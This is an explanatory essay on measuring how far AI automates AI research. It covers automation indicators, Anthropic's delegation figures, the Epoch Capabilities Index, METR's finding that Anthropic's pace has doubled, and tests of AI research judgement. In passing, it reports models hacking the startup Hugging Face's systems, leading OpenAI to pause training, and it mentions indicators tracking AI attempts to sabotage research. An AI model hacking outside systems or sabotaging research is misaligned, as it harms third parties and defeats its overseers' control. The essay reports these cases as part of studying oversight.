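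| Headcount | Fewer researchers do the same work | The company; outsiders can estimate it from sites such as LinkedIn | Funding and strategy also affect hiring |
| Distribution of computing power | A larger share goes to running AI for the company's own research | The company; outsiders can make rough estimates | Customer demand changes the shares too |
| Capital share | Computing takes a larger share of research spending | The company's accountants | Chip prices and larger training runs also raise it |
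| Trials | AI working alone does as well as people who have AI | The company or a research group | The result depends on the tasks and on the people's skill |
| Staff surveys | People report larger gains on more kinds of task | The company or a contractor | People misjudge their own gains |

To measure how staff spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. It would separate ordinary research, such as designing experiments, from work that exists because of AI, such as instructing agents and debugging their output. If the second category grew from 10% of the week to 50%, that would be strong evidence of automation, but it would not show much about the pace of research. People may spend half the week checking agents' output because the agents produce a lot of good work or because they produce a lot of bad work.

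A company's headcount can rise even as AI automates more of its work. As long as some essential tasks need people, AI makes those people more valuable, so the company may keep hiring until shortly before it could do without them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Such growth neither shows nor rules out automation. Chan and colleagues also propose recording how performance varies among researchers, using proxies such as salaries and computing budgets, because a widening gap could mean that some people use AI far better than others.

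Capital share is the easiest of the six to calculate:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ all research spending

A hypothetical company spends $300 million a year on researchers and $700 million on computing, a capital share of 70%. If chip prices rise by 20% and nothing else changes, computing costs $840 million and the share rises to about 74%. A reader could avoid mistaking this for automation by checking how the company distributes its computing power, because the proportion used to run AI for researchers would not have changed.

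Outsiders can only roughly estimate how AI companies divide their computing power. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. Nobody outside the companies can say how much goes to running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing that amount with the computing power used to serve customers, because both will rise as a company grows, but only automation should make the internal use rise faster.

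A trial of this kind would have three groups: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. How to interpret the result depends on the rules for the mixed group. If its members mainly review the AI's work and the group beats AI alone, human review still improves the work. The same result isn't evidence about review if the people and the AI split the tasks and work side by side. Surveys are much cheaper and can compare teams, for example on whether AI helps safety researchers as much as those who train new models. But people may not report a gain on a task they no longer think of as part of their job.

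Most of the remaining indicators concern oversight, such as those that track faults in AI-written work and attempts by AI systems to sabotage research. Two of them also matter for the feedback loop. A company could list the actions its AI may take without approval, and survey how much AI influences important decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run. These decisions may be the last part of the work to need people.

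Automating the last part of a company's research could matter more than automating everything before it. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might automate nearly all its research and still progress only as fast as people can do one remaining task, such as choosing the overall direction. Automating that task could then speed up progress dramatically, yet an automation index might rise only from 96% to 100%, a much smaller change than Anthropic reported for six months of 2026. Most of the indicators also lag, because they record automation that has already happened.

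Companies may not want to publish this information. Competitors could see how a company divides its resources from its distribution of computing power, and a company that fears regulation could understate how much it has automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outside contractors could run the surveys so that every company gets the same questions.

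### Delegation and progress in 2026

Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's measured AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the obvious measure of whether AI progress also sped up. It uses all the available results to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

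Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of about 16 points a year. These scores show no sign of a sharp acceleration.

Even a steady gain of 15 points a year is already exponential growth if each point stands for the same percentage gain in capability, as the calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes. Acceleration would mean that the number of points gained each year was rising.

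Such a steep rise in delegation may also have little effect on the pace of progress. If the 26% is a share of researchers' time, and the work Claude leads now takes them no time, Amdahl's law implies that their output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which accounts for computing power and larger training runs, overall progress would then be about 1.12 times as fast. An index that rose by 15 points a year would instead rise by about 17, a difference of only about one point over six months.

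This calculation leaves out the larger body of work in which Claude only collaborates, which it presumably also speeds up. The lines of code that Anthropic's staff merge suggest a researcher uplift of about 1.6 to 3, which would give 18 to 23 points a year by the same formula. A year at 23 points should be easy to tell from a year at 15, but a year at 18 could be mistaken for ordinary variation between releases. The record is therefore evidence against a very large effect across the industry before September, but is compatible with a modest one.

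Several things could also hide or delay an effect, most simply the time between research and release. If Claude's share rose evenly, it led only about 5% of the work in March. A model released in September and based on research from six months earlier would have benefited little from the delegation in August, which may not affect public scores until 2027.

Limits on computing power could hide AI's contribution, because a slowdown in chip supply might cancel out a gain from AI. Diminishing returns could hide it too. If ideas are getting harder to find, the index would have bent downwards without more research effort, and AI may have helped keep it straight. A steady line therefore doesn't show that AI contributes nothing. Showing that would require knowing how the index would have moved if AI systems had done no research.

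Training pauses explain much less. Ghaffary reported in September that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of the startup Hugging Face. Even a pause that stopped all progress everywhere for a month would reduce a year's gain of 15 points by only about 1.25 points.

Either measure could also be poor. Anthropic's index may exaggerate the rise because of hindsight and the sharp cut-off between levels. The capabilities index covers the best model from any company, so a change inside one company may not affect it. It also becomes less informative when models get nearly everything right on most benchmarks, because the score then depends on a few hard tests.

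Cunningham and colleagues also describe the possibility that AI speeds up progress in "narrow" abilities, such as making code run faster, but not in the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. This probably doesn't explain the steady line, because benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers, and a narrow acceleration should appear there first.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The technology writer Ramez Naam was sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

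Naam's evidence deserves some weight because a company's own research tasks are closer to the first link of the loop than a general benchmark is. If newer models were much better researchers, they should complete more of these tasks. But a pass rate can stay flat while models get further through each task before failing, which could still save people a lot of time. Amodei and Naam may also both be right, because AI can help build AI, which is enough for the weakest meaning of recursive self-improvement, without any explosion in the results.

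### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a more definite threshold, which Chan and colleagues quote as "compressing two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The company looks for a doubling in the pace of progress that lasts and is due to AI.

The test must establish whether AI caused any speedup. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an increase from roughly 8 points a year to 15. By this rough measure, the pace of progress had nearly doubled before coding agents did much of the work, so a doubled pace alone would be weak evidence of AI's contribution.

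OpenAI's equivalent threshold covers a different part of the loop, the help researchers get from a model. Chan and colleagues report that a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when it helps as much, compared with 2024, as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could meet this standard without speeding up progress if every team was waiting for chips.

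METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report criticised it for overlooking a large speed-up short of full automation. A test based on pace avoids this mistake. By August, Anthropic was saying in a new risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR then examined the question with internal data and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR thought this was largely because of help from AI.

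METR's access makes this the best evidence so far that progress inside an AI company has accelerated. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute, one of the main alternative explanations. Extra staff and extra computing power for experiments are harder to rule out from the published account, and METR described AI's role as a guess.

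METR also cautioned that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade, with less change in "messy" work that is hard to define. It added that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest year look better by comparison. The evaluators disagreed among themselves on some points.

A company can make as much progress in one year as in the previous two combined without doubling its pace. Suppose it made 4 units of progress in one year, 6 in the next and 10 in the third. The third year equals the first two combined, but the pace has risen by only two thirds since the second year.

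Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" and METR's "around twice as fast" are compatible because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with the year before. Both statements are true of the invented company in the table.

| | Earlier year | Latest year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on the pace | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
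| Effect of everything else | 1.0 | 1.33 times | 1.33 times |
| Pace compared with the earlier year without AI | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 2 times |

The company is moving twice as fast as a year ago, but it has not crossed the threshold in Anthropic's test because AI makes it only 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI. Another company could cross the threshold without doubling its pace over the year. If AI's effect on its pace rose from 1.5 times to 2.25 times while everything else stayed the same, that company would be moving only 1.5 times as fast as the year before.

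METR's finding is also compatible with a steady capabilities index. A company that starts behind its competitors can double its pace without raising the best score in the industry. METR's evidence runs to late October and includes models that are not yet public. If the acceleration is real and other companies share it, the index should begin to rise faster as those models come out. Anyone who doubts METR's conclusion can therefore write down a forecast now. A rise of 30 points over the next twelve months would mean that the whole industry's pace had doubled, while a rise of 15 points, as before, would mean that Anthropic's acceleration was confined either to the company or to the benchmarks METR saw.

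Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's own analysis and on where the company stands in relation to its policy.

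### Can AI choose what to try next?

Anthropic says that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse than people at choosing goals. If people stay much better at deciding what to try, their judgement could become the bottleneck for the whole self-improvement loop.

With each new model, Anthropic gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The figure of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't mean that Claude could make a real training run 52 times as fast. The goal and the scoring were also fixed in advance.

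Company system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks, contain more mixed results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises the cards for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but seldom solved complex debugging problems.

To test judgement more directly, Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open question, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. For each one, Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher did.

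Claude Opus 4.5, the best model available in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Anthropic warns that this isn't a fair comparison of people and AI, because it picked moments when the person could have done better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

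If the model's suggestion wins 64% of the time when the person has gone astray and 20% of the time when the person has chosen well, the person would have to go astray in about 68% of comparisons for the model to win half of them. Skilled researchers presumably go astray much less often than that, so over a whole job they would still choose the better step more often than the model.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more useful than either figure alone, because every model was tested on the same moments. Even so, with only 129 moments, chance could move each percentage by eight or nine points. The judge also knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, and an untested suggestion from the model can easily look better than a choice known to have failed. A fairer test would let the researcher and the model continue from the same point and compare their results.

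Kirgis and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

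Two cases can't establish how often agents would fail, and authors may be harsh judges of a rival answer to their own question. But this study tested finished research, whereas Anthropic's comparison tested single steps. An agent that often picks a slightly better step may still produce a poor paper, because it has to make dozens of such choices in a row and notice when the whole approach is wrong. However, Favaro and Clark argue in Anthropic's essay that AI advances mostly through small improvements and rarely through brilliant ideas. If they are right, agents' weak judgement would slow recursive self-improvement but not stop it.

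### Disclosures that would tell the explanations apart

Public information isn't enough to determine whether AI, extra staff or extra chips caused faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could feasibly publish to help answer this question. The most important unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending, and how many of their technical advances come from AI.

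| Open question | Disclosure that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Is algorithmic efficiency growing faster? | Computing power used to train each model since 2024 |
| Did outside inputs cause the acceleration? | Yearly spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers |
| Does a better model add much to research? | A randomised trial of successive models on real research |
| Is AI making the discoveries? | The share of technical advances that AI produced |
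| Do chips limit what researchers can do? | Trials or manager surveys that vary staff and computing power |

The spending figures are used to calculate how much research effort has grown, and therefore how much progress each unit of effort yields. Suppose that in a year a company triples its staff and its computing power for experiments, and increases its computing power for running AI researchers a hundredfold. Cunningham and colleagues would combine these growth rates by weighting each by its share of spending.

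Total research effort has grown about 3.1 times if AI researchers take up 1% of the budget, and about 4.3 times if they take up 10%. If algorithmic efficiency triples in both cases, the return to research is about 0.97 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. Acceleration would then become self-sustaining at a gain of about 16% per point on the capabilities index in the first case and about 20% in the second. An outsider who doesn't know the budget can't tell which threshold applies.

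The ideal way to find out whether computing power is a bottleneck would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, but this is expensive. A company could save money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both. Suppose they answer 1.1 times, 1.3 times and 1.9 times. If the benefit of doubling one input did not depend on the supply of the other, doubling both would give 1.1 × 1.3, or 1.43 times. The answer of 1.9 means that a shortage of each input limits the benefit of adding the other, and that AI researchers alone would add little. Managers may guess badly, but they are better placed to guess than anyone outside the company.

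McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid helping competitors. That concern is reasonable for research methods but applies much less to a budget share or a growth rate.

The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed could deal with part of the problem. McCandlish says the plan is separate from METR's assessment, which covered about 11 weeks. Evaluators who stay at the company could see the same indicators before and after each new model, instead of reconstructing earlier months from old records.

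They could also register forecasts before the company trains its next model. For example, given the planned staff and computing power, they might forecast one score for the model if AI has doubled the pace of research and another if AI has made little difference. They could keep the document confidential and publish its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. Once the model was finished, they could announce which forecast came closer without revealing how the company built it.
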